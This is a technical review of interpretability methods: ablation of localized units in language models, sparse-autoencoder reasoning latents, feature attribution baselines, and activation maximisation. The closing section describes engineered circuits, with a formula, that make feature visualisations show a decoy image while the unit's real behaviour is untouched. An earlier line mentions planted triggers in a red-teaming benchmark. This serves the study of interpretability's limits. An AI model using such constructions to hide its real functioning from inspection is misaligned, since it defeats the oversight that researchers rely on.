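For each localizer, the study separately zeroed the 1 percent of units with the highest t-values, the 1 percent with the lowest, and a random 1 percent, using 15 random selections per model. If the localizer finds units that the task depends on, zeroing the units with the highest t-values should harm task performance the most.

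Zeroing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than zeroing the bottom or random units on any of the six tests. On MATH, zeroing the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than zeroing the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, zeroing the top arithmetic units lowered accuracy more than zeroing the top theory-of-mind units.

Jamaa and colleagues treat the units with the lowest t-values as the least involved in the task, but a unit with a t-value of −8 responds more to the control texts than to the task texts. The bottom units for arithmetic are those with the strongest bias toward easy sums. They could well matter for mathematics, which makes the result for them less strange than it seems.

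Random units don't have this problem, and the top units did no better than them. But only five models were tested on MathVista and MMStar, so a real difference on those benchmarks could easily have gone undetected.

The contrasts have obvious confounds. The false-photograph stories contain no human characters, so a unit that responds to any mention of people would pass as a theory-of-mind unit. The hard sums have longer numbers than the easy ones, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers would pass as a reasoning unit.

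### What zeroing does to a network

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object to the ablation as well as the selection. Activations are seldom zero, so setting one to zero can put the network in a state it never encounters in normal use. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 48 and 52. Zeroing it changes it by at least 48, which is twelve times its normal range of 4. The output may collapse because later layers have never received such a value, even if the variation between 48 and 52 has no bearing on the task.

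Some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just rounding those activations can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the localizer may have picked such neurons, which would explain the damage without assuming a language network. A random 1 percent of units would include few of them.

Using the t-statistic makes it somewhat less likely that a unit is selected just because its activations are large. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 20, so t doesn't change. A unit with very large activations would still be selected if they differed consistently between sentences and non-words, and zeroing it could then do damage out of proportion to any contribution it makes to language.

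A less disruptive ablation replaces each activation with its average over many texts. *Activation patching* is better still because it uses the value the same unit takes on another text, but it also shows only that the units are necessary. To find parts of a model that are also sufficient, Hanna and colleagues looked for *circuits*, small sets of connections that can still do a task when everything else in the model receives activations from a different text.

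Researchers found circuits for ten tasks in five models. The median overlap (intersection over union) was 0.15 between two circuits for grammar or word meaning, and 0.11 between one of these and a circuit for reasoning or knowledge. By that measure, there is no single language network. But the circuits for grammar and word meaning performed better on each other's tasks than on the reasoning and knowledge tasks, so they may share some mechanisms.

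### More stories and several contrasts

With only ten stories per set, chance alone can produce large differences between the averages. If no unit responded differently to the two kinds of story and activations were normally distributed, 1 percent of units would still have a t above about 2.55, which corresponds to a gap of more than 1.1 standard deviations between the averages. With 240 texts per set, the cutoff for the top 1 percent would be a gap of only about 0.2 standard deviations.

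Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied stories and keeping only units that several contrasts all select. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) did both in *On Emergent Social World Models*, using 1,400 new texts in four groups and testing 20 models. One group resembles the original contrast. In another, the target and control texts tell the same story. For example, Ben turns down an offer of 1 euro, unaware that a computer glitch has reduced it. The target text ends by asking what Ben believes about the offer, and the control text ends by asking how much money he will get. This comparison rules out units that respond to any story about people.

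Two of the groups contain several kinds of target or control text. The *conjunctive* method calculates t for every pairing of a target kind with a control kind, and gives the unit the lowest result:

score = minimum of t(target kind, control kind) over all pairings.

A unit with t-values of 9, 7 and 0.4 is rejected because its score is its lowest t-value, 0.4, but it might score very high if the researcher pooled all the texts.

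Across all models and localizers, ablating the selected units reduced theory-of-mind performance slightly but reliably more than ablating the same number of units with t-values near zero. These units are a better control than the bottom units of Jamaa and colleagues because they respond about equally to both input sets. The result came mainly from two of the four groups, including the one about money games.

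The conjunctive method made no detectable difference to the harm. Its lists shared half to two thirds of their units with those from pooling, and they generalized less well to texts left out of the selection. Like a factorial design, the method can exclude only properties that the comparisons separate. For example, if every target text requires the reader to remember who has what, and every control group includes some texts that don't, a unit that helps with this may pass every comparison.

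There is some evidence of this problem. Ablating units from the two successful groups harmed entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box, about as much as it harmed theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the tasks may share tracking mechanisms. Ablation also harmed the understanding of implied meaning, but they couldn't establish that this harm was greater than the harm to general language ability.

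### Pairs that differ by a word or two

Another way to reduce confounds is to compare nearly identical texts. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other has a small error. For each phenomenon, they picked the top 1 percent of units in seven models.

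Splitting the pairs in half and selecting units separately from each half produced two lists that shared between 63 and 95 percent of their units, depending on the phenomenon. Repeating this with only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical", reduced the overlap to 1.03 percent, about what chance would produce. If units with very large activations always reached the top of the ranking, they would have appeared in both lists in the second test too.

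Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop for selected units varied widely, from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. Replacing activations with their averages also did more harm when applied to the selected units than to random ones. Phenomena for which the same units were selected more consistently did not show significantly larger drops in accuracy, so consistent selection isn't a sign that the model relies on those units.

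Some of the phenomena were types of agreement, such as a verb matching its subject or "these" matching a plural noun. The lists for these types shared 15 to 23 percent of their units with each other, but only 6 to 8 percent with lists for other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category within the models.

They also swapped nouns or verbs for others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units selected by this comparison overlapped with the agreement units by 13 percent, only a little less than the units for different types of agreement overlapped with each other. Some of the "agreement" units may therefore respond to any word that doesn't fit.

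The strongest evidence for specialised units comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains. Each problem had a close variant with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15. For each task, they picked the top 0.1 percent of neurons and replaced their activations with those from the variant. They then measured the loss of accuracy on the other tasks.

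| Domain the neurons came from | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Zeroing and averaging gave similar results, so the choice of ablation probably doesn't explain why Han and colleagues succeeded where Jamaa and colleagues failed. The studies differ in too many other ways to identify the cause, but one likely factor is how Han and colleagues selected neurons. They multiplied each activation difference by a gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if the activation changed. A neuron whose activation differs between the two texts without affecting the answer therefore gets a low score. Social reasoning, the closest of the four domains to theory of mind, still shows the smallest effect.

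The method used to rank neurons can reverse a conclusion. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, located and ablated language-specific neurons as part of an audit of 17 models. The ablation affected languages unequally, but the asymmetry reversed when they ranked neurons by a different method.

### Inserting telltale words

Researchers can also edit the text instead of the network, which avoids putting the network into unfamiliar internal states and tests a unit's name more directly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for sparse autoencoder latents that seem to represent reasoning. Earlier studies had found such latents by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. But step-by-step solutions contain many words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so this comparison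 would also pick a latent that only responds to one of these words.

For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues picked the 100 latents whose activations best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. They found the words and short phrases in the reasoning text that activated each latent most, then inserted a few of them into the web text. If a latent represents reasoning, these insertions shouldn't raise its activation much, because the edited text still contains no reasoning.

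In 22 combinations, between 45 and 90 percent of the latents responded to the inserted words. A latent counted as responding if its activation rose by a statistically significant amount of at least 0.2 standard deviations under the most effective of several ways of inserting the words. With a threshold of 0.8, the share in the three main models was between 23 and 66 percent. Small rises are weak evidence against a latent's name, since the latent could respond slightly to "therefore" and much more to an actual argument.

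Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining latents more stringently. A language model generated a hypothesis about what each latent responded to. It then tried to write text without reasoning that activated the latent, and to paraphrase reasoning text so that the meaning stayed the same but the latent no longer activated. The model had up to ten rounds to find at least three examples of each kind. None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

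This test is very strict. A dog detector would fail it if someone trying to make it fail could find three wolves that activated it and three odd photographs of dogs that didn't. The researchers also note that a latent could combine such phrases with some aspect of reasoning, or information about reasoning could be spread over many latents.

The researchers give a mathematical reason to expect sparse autoencoders to learn latents for phrases. Training penalizes non-zero latent values. In a simplified model with penalty strength λ, this shrinks every value by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. If λ is 0.2 and a recurring word contributes 1 in a single direction, the autoencoder keeps 0.9 of it. If reasoning varies so much from text to text that a signal of the same total strength is spread over 900 directions, each direction typically gets about 0.033, which is below the cutoff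 of 0.1. By the researchers' formula, less than 0.3 percent of that signal's energy (its sum of squares) survives on average. Real training is more complicated, so this only illustrates how a bias toward phrases could arise.

### From an effect to a name

In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified three of the selected latents in one model, one at a time. The model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. Even the two larger drops don't show that those latents were important for reasoning, because forcing a model to use "wait" far too often could also ruin its answers. The researchers don't treat the effect of amplifying a latent as a reliable sign of whether it represents reasoning.

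Ablation has the same weakness because answering even a simple question requires several abilities. If removing some units lowers accuracy on multiple-choice questions about false beliefs, those units could contribute to any of the abilities the questions require.

| What the units might do | What else would get worse without them |
|---|---|
| Work out what a character believes | Predicting what would surprise someone |
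| Keep track of where objects are | Questions about objects in boxes |
| Tell characters apart by name | Most stories with several people |
| Turn a choice into the letter A or B | Every multiple-choice test |

Testing other tasks, as Han and colleagues did, can exclude some of these explanations, but not those based on something that the tasks in a domain share and the other tasks lack. Vocabulary could be one such difference, since social problems mention feelings and physical problems mention materials. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an older model that can represent the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning problems. Its neurons separated language tasks from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning, so vocabulary alone probably isn't the explanation.

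Ablating a group of units also shows only their combined effect. If removing 1,310 units destroys a model's grammar, this doesn't mean that any particular one of them detects anything grammatical. Wu and colleagues tested single neurons that seemed highly selective for a concept. In one model, their selectivity fell from a d′ of about 6 on the texts used to choose them to about 2 on new texts. Fixing such a neuron at a chosen value made the output worse without making the model write about the concept, whereas adding a direction spread over many neurons did. Finding no effect doesn't show that a unit is unused either, because the model may also use another unit that carries the same information.

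Predicting a specific change is more informative than predicting that accuracy will fall. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model should continue with "are". If some units represent whether the subject is plural, replacing their activations with those from "The key on the cabinet" should change the continuation to "is" without affecting the model's other behaviour. General damage wouldn't produce such a precise change. But "keys" also ends in s, unlike "key", so units that respond to the final letter could produce the same switch. To separate the two explanations, the researcher needs a pair such as "men" and "man".

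## What feature attribution leaves for the reader to supply

Feature attribution takes one input at a time and scores each part of it, such as a pixel or a word, by how much that part contributed to a chosen number inside the network. That number is usually the output for a class, but Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that it can also be the response of a hidden neuron. So if a photograph of a dog on a lawn strongly activates a unit, a researcher can ask which pixels are responsible. This offers more than a two-set comparison, because the high scores should fall on the lawn for a grass detector and on the dog for a dog detector.

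### Three ways to score the parts

The simplest method multiplies each part's value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the activation f changes as that value changes:

score of part i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In Feucht and Bau's example of a three-input neuron, the gradients are the weights, so each score is an input multiplied by its weight. The scores are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to the activation.

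This works because a ReLU neuron with a positive sum outputs a plain weighted sum. A deep network's response is not a plain weighted sum and can flatten out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though it is the only input that could have produced the activation.

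Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, starts from a *baseline* x′, an input meant to represent the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

score of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

With a baseline of 0 in the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. Using 20 to 300 points along the line usually gives a good enough average.

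*Occlusion* needs no gradients. It replaces one part of the input, for instance with a grey square, and records how far the activation falls:

score of part p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced).

### How the baseline changes the scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a unit that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. Suppose x₁ is 1 if a picture contains fur, x₂ is 1 if it contains a pointed ear, and each is otherwise 0. The unit would be on only for pictures with both.

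| Method | Baseline or replacement values | Score for fur | Score for ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | None | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | No fur, no ear (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Fur, no ear (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | No fur, no ear (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | Fur, no ear (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

With the baseline (1, 0), fur has the same value in the baseline as in the real input, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and fur gets no credit. The unit and the picture are the same in every row. Sarpong and Commey argue that neither baseline is wrong, because the scores explain different things. One set explains why the unit is on for this picture rather than for a blank one, and the other explains why it is on for this picture rather than for a furry animal without pointed ears. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

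*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that when the baseline is zero, as with a black image, inputs close to zero never show up on the map. If a unit detects black noses, the map could mark every part of the dog except the nose. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a common remedy, averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from a dataset. This makes the result less dependent on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose the dataset.

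Even with an agreed baseline, the scores don't determine the rule the unit follows. A unit that computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 also gets scores of 0.5 and 0.5 from integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0). On a picture with fur but no pointed ear, though, this unit's activation is 0.5 and the other unit's is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) examined this with datasets built from logical rules. None of the methods they analysed captured all the necessary information in every scenario.

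### Picking an input that contains the answer

An attribution map can only mark what is in the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a giveaway for the class. In one task, they pasted a tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as reliant if adding the giveaway to other images switched its answer to the matching class more than 85 percent of the time.

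When the researchers explained images that contained the tag or the stripes, the maps marked these signals. When the images didn't contain the signals, the maps from models that relied on them were too similar to those from normal models to reveal the problem. The maps were less effective for blur, even when it was present. They also marked signals in models that didn't use them. To confirm a suspicion, the researchers advise explaining inputs that contain the suspected signal, so the reader must already have a particular signal in mind.

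In one study, 200 people judged whether dog-breed classifiers were fit for use. None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been told what might be wrong. Among those who had been told, only a method based on user-defined concepts helped, and only when there were visible signs of the problem. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals. But in a benchmark with planted triggers, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), 16 attribution methods performed poorly even when given images that contained the trigger.

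Researchers who want to explain a hidden unit often start with its top-activating inputs. If the probing dataset has no wolves, no map will show that the unit also responds to them.

### From a highlighted ear to a name

Suppose the map for a dog photograph highlights one ear. The unit might detect ears, fur, triangles or the colour brown, since all four occupy the same pixels. The formulas score pixels, and the reader has to decide which property of those pixels the unit detects.

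The rest of the picture can help the reader choose between interpretations. If the whole dog is brown and furry but the map highlights only the ear, that is weak evidence against "brown" and "fur". *Feature salience* (2026) argues that maps tend to follow whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative for the task, so the map may highlight the ear just because it is outlined against the sky.

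*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an attribution map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map marks the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether their colour, their shape or both mattered. The maps in the study highlighted the head or upper body for almost any bird.

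Attribution maps cannot show some properties of an image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found in a user study that maps drew people's attention to the highlighted features. It warned that this may lead people to neglect general properties such as colour and image quality, which do not belong to particular pixels. Maps can also fail to convey texture. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which scores concepts that researchers supply, found fur to be highly significant for a picture of a bear, while a popular attribution method marked the bear's head and feet.

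People can also misread attribution maps when there are only two possible answers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used networks for which the researchers knew whether the picture or a caption printed on it mattered more. Fifty people viewed the maps and identified the right answer 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

Achtibat and colleagues try to close the gap by tracing the output back through one channel (a set of units that apply the same weights across the image) at a time, producing a separate map for each. Their method also shows example images in which each channel contributed most to the output. In the flicker image, it separated a channel for "dots" on the torso from one for a "red spot" on the head, and found that the dots mattered most.

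This improves on a single map, but the researchers chose the channel names themselves, "based on our subjective understanding of the representative examples". A channel named "red spot" also needs evidence for its name, so the method explains one unit using others that are just as hard to name.

### Units that respond because something is missing

One candidate for what the neuron that separated dogs from cars detected was "anything that isn't metal". Feature attribution can't credit any pixel for this, because the absence of metal isn't located in any particular part of a dog photograph.

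In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit has an *encoded absence* of a concept in a given input if adding the concept would lower the unit's activation. A network can easily build such a unit. It needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and another source of activation to suppress.

A unit might help to recognise Irish setters by computing x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is 1 for a reddish coat and x₂ is 1 for a spaniel's muzzle. A setter has the values (1, 0). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the coat a score of 1 and the muzzle a score of 0, because the muzzle is absent from both the picture and the baseline. These scores would suggest that the unit detects reddish coats. A baseline with a spaniel's muzzle would give the muzzle a score of 1, but a reader would have little reason to choose that baseline without already suspecting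 that the muzzle matters.

Hesse and colleagues make two changes. First, they calculate the same unit's scores on pictures of other things and look for negative values. For example, on a spaniel with a reddish coat, (1, 1), the muzzle gets a score of −1. Second, they search for the inputs that minimize the unit's value, whereas researchers normally look for those that maximize it. They use the value before ReLU because ReLU would hide any differences below zero.

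In a small experiment, a network was trained to tell pictures with a green pixel from pictures without one. For the output that means "no green pixel", ordinary attribution marked the red and blue pixels, which are irrelevant to the answer. When the same output was explained for a picture with a green pixel, that pixel got a negative score.

Researchers looked for encoded absences in three networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a small patch into a random corner of each, and measured the average activation again.

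| Network | No patch | Random patch | One of the most activating patches | One of the least activating patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The researchers picked the last group of patches for their low activation, so some drop was expected. But in VGG19 these patches removed about two thirds of the activation, compared with a tenth for random patches, so clutter in the corner doesn't explain the drop. In several cases, patches showing one dog breed suppressed a unit that was important for a similar breed. For example, patches showing a Leonberger suppressed a unit important for border collies. This evidence comes from looking at examples, and the viewer chooses the name "Leonberger" just as they would any other label.

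Overlooking absences causes practical problems. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. An existing remedy penalises the model during training if the patch contributes to the output "benign". The model trained this way was 77 percent accurate on photographs without patches, but recognised only 17 percent of malignant lesions when a patch was present. It had apparently learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy.

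Penalising the patch's effect on the "malignant" output as well raised these figures to 81 and 43 percent. The 81 percent matches the figure for a model trained on unbiased photographs, and the researchers conclude that they had removed the bias. However, some of it seems to have remained, since the 43 percent is well below the 88 percent of malignant lesions that the same model recognised without a patch.

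Feature attribution still depends on the choice of inputs, because a negative score can appear only if some picture contains the concept that suppresses the neuron. Attribution is also noisy, so a negative score doesn't prove that the neuron encodes the absence of that concept.

### Explaining a response by its resemblance to known images

Some regions of the macaque brain respond more to bodies than to objects, yet certain objects activate them strongly. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) developed a form of attribution to identify what those objects have in common with bodies.

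Researchers recorded from two body-selective regions while monkeys looked at 475 pictures of a computer-generated macaque in various poses. For each recording site, which picks up several neurons, they trained a model to predict the response as a weighted sum of features from an image network. Although the training images included no objects, the models' predictions for objects correlated with the recorded responses at about 94 percent of sites in one region and 95 percent in the other. This suggests that bodies and objects activate the cells partly through the same features.

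To explain the response to an object, the method finds the most similar body picture. It multiplies each picture's features by the site's weights, which removes features that don't affect the site, and then calculates the cosine similarity between the weighted features of the two pictures. Suppose the features are "long and thin", "brown" and "shiny", with weights 2, 0 and 1. An arm with the values (3, 2, 0) and an umbrella with (3, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.69 before weighting. After weighting, the values are (6, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 2), and the similarity is 0.95.

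Finally, the method traces the shared features back to the pixels of both pictures, producing a map for each. In the example, it would mark the umbrella's length but not its shine, because the arm isn't shiny. The total strength of each map can't exceed the similarity of the two pictures, so a poor match produces a faint map instead of a misleading one.

Using real recordings, Lappe and colleagues found objects with long parts that matched arms and shoulders, and others that matched tails, heads or torsos. Some sites responded to stubby objects, which matched crouching poses. Different sites could respond to different parts of the same object.

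Showing two pictures side by side narrows the candidate properties more than highlighting one region does, because a candidate has to be present in both pictures. But the comparison needs a reference set, and here every reference picture showed the same artificial monkey, so an umbrella could only be matched to part of a monkey. If the reference pictures had shown trees, the closest match might have been a branch, and a reader might have named the feature accordingly.

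Some objects that activated a site strongly had no clear match among the body pictures that activated it most. Lappe and colleagues suggest that the cells may respond best to features that the reference set lacks, or that the model may have missed something. They propose showing monkeys only the highlighted fragments, which would test the cells directly, not just the model of them.

### Checking scores against interventions

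Attribution is still useful. If it gives the lawn no credit in picture after picture, "grass" becomes much less likely, which comparing averages on the same pictures couldn't show. Attribution can also reveal cues nobody was looking for. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, they found that the word "charles" pushed the network toward classifying a question as yes-or-no. Words are easier to name than image regions, although "charles" could still stand for male names or for the basketball player in that question.

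Attribution scores also imply predictions that a researcher can check. If the ear's score is 0.5, removing the ear should lower the activation by about 0.5. This is a better test than judging whether the map looks sensible. Khakzar and colleagues note that comparing maps with human annotations penalises a correct map if the network relies on something outside the annotated object.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this into two conditions for a faithful attribution. *Agreement* requires the change predicted from the scores to be within some tolerance ξ of the change observed after an intervention:

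|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

*Validity* requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model was trained to handle.

The unit that needs both fur and a pointed ear shows how demanding agreement is.

| What is removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Drop predicted by gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ear | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
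| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No pair of scores fits all three rows, because each score would have to be 1 and so would their sum. The best compromise is two thirds each, which is off by a third in every row. Calling scores faithful therefore makes little sense without stating which interventions they should predict, and how closely.

Occlusion tends to fail on validity. If a classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, they probably included no dogs with a grey square over one ear, so the activation may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the ear is hidden. Researchers raise the same objection to setting activations to zero. Gradients avoid strange inputs, but they measure the effect of a tiny change, which may poorly predict the effect of removing the ear.

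Madsen and colleagues address this by training the model for the intervention. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked words, so masking a word gives it the kind of input it was trained on. Fine-tuning can prepare an existing model in the same way, but it may also change the unit the researcher wanted to explain.

Passing both tests would confirm that the ear matters, but it wouldn't show which property of the ear the neuron responds to, because masking removes the ear, some fur, a triangle and a patch of brown together. To separate them, the researcher would have to change one and leave the others, for instance by recolouring the ear.

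For this reason, Madsen and colleagues treat the accuracy of a name as a separate requirement. In their example, a variable inside a model is labeled "sports" but also encodes information about gender. Even if the scores correctly predicted the effect of every change to that variable, a reader who relied on the label would not know that gender was involved.

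## Searching backwards from a neuron to the inputs or concepts behind it

Feature attribution explains a neuron's response to a chosen input. A backward search starts from the neuron alone and looks for whatever activates it most, either by building an artificial input or by going through a list of labelled concepts. Although researchers don't have to guess "dog" beforehand, their expectations can still influence the search, because they decide which inputs or concepts count as acceptable answers. This decision can change the result completely.

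### Building an image step by step

*Activation maximisation* keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an image to raise a neuron's activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic step as

x ← x + η × ∂f/∂x,

where x is the image, f is the activation and η is the size of the step. The gradient ∂f/∂x measures how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Every step therefore brightens the pixels that raise the activation and darkens those that lower it.

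On its own, this step rarely produces useful pictures. For the three-input neuron in Feucht and Bau's example, the gradient always equals the weights, so the inputs would grow forever. In a deep network, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn, the result is often a fine-grained pattern like those in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network in ways people barely notice. Researchers therefore maximise

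f(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is a penalty that is larger for images they consider unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

*SALVE* (2025) applies a typical version of this loop to sparse autoencoder latents:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Transform the image slightly at random.
3. Run the network on the result and record the latent's activation.
4. Subtract one penalty for large pixel values and another for differences between neighbouring pixels.
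5. Adjust the pixels to raise the total, then return to step 2.

The random transformations act as a further penalty. If they include small rotations, for instance, a pattern that activates the neuron only when every pixel is exactly in place will stop doing so, so the loop tends to produce larger, more robust shapes.

### Assumptions built into the picture

The three-input neuron, with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, shows how much a penalty can matter. If its inputs are three neighbouring pixels, we can compare the best "image" under two penalties.

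| Penalty | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sum of the squared pixel values | 0.34 | −0.02 | 1.01 |
| The same, plus half the sum of the squared differences between neighbours | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Brightening the second pixel slightly lowers the neuron's activation, but the smoothing penalty makes that pixel as bright as the first because its neighbours are bright. Someone who saw only the smoother image would reasonably conclude that the neuron responds to all three pixels. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the same concern that hand-designed penalties "may introduce external biases".

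Some methods adjust the settings of an image generator, often one trained on photographs, instead of adjusting pixels directly, so they can only produce images the generator can draw. Such built-in assumptions can affect the results. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studied latents in a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture over many steps. For one latent, the method produced human figures at two of the three steps where the latent was most active. At the third, it produced plain images that resembled the method's prior, the kind of image it tends to produce regardless of the latent.

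The starting noise also matters because the loop finds only a local maximum. If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, a starting image that is slightly more dog-like may lead to a dog, and the researcher may never see the car. Running the loop from several starting points reduces this risk. In the diffusion model, the human figures appeared from different starting points, and the real images that activated the latent also contained people, so the starting noise probably didn't cause the figures.

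Newer methods try to learn what makes an image look natural instead of using fixed rules. *VITAL* (2025) adjusts an image until its features inside the network have the same distribution as those of real images. In two user studies, people found the results easier to interpret than those of earlier methods, but an image that is easier to interpret doesn't necessarily show more accurately what the neuron detects. For a hidden neuron, the real images are ones that already activate it, so the method again depends on a probing dataset.

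### Whether the images help people predict a response

If an artificial image isolates what activates a neuron, it should help people predict how hiding part of a photograph changes the neuron's activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with units from InceptionV1. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

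Most participants first saw nine reference images for the unit. Depending on the group, these were artificial images, strongly activating photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. A control group saw no reference images. Each of the five groups had 50 participants recruited online, and two of the researchers also took every version of the test.

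| Reference images | Online participants correct | Researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Mixture | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The artificial images improved scores by only 7 percentage points over no images, and ordinary photographs helped just as much. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored 63 percent without any information about the unit.

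This result is evidence against the idea that artificial images separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies it, such as a dog's eye from the rest of its face, but it doesn't show that the images are useless. Results varied widely between units, and people did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black. The squares had a fixed size, so they couldn't always cover the relevant part of an image precisely. The study tested only one method of making artificial images, published in 2017, and its result may not apply to newer methods.

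### Why a maximum says little about ordinary inputs

Even a perfect search would find only the neuron's highest activation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which that maximum has nothing to do with the neuron's usual behaviour. In their example, F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to donuts. They trained a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an artificial image, which is easy because the loop starts with noise and never produces anything quite like a photograph. With k as a very large number, the circuit amounts to

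A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is 0 and A equals F. For an artificial image, E is 0, so the second term is 0 and A equals D. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a donut. Giving every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 a misleading picture in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

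In another network, they added units that stay silent on photographs but respond to the unusually high activations that artificial images produce. The artificial images generated for all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Somebody has to build such circuits on purpose, and Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be a realistic threat, so they also examined ordinary networks. If an artificial image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They found that the network processed artificial images largely along different paths. They also proved that the method can be guaranteed to work only if you already know a lot about the network, because knowing where a function peaks doesn't determine its values elsewhere unless you know what sort of function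 it is.

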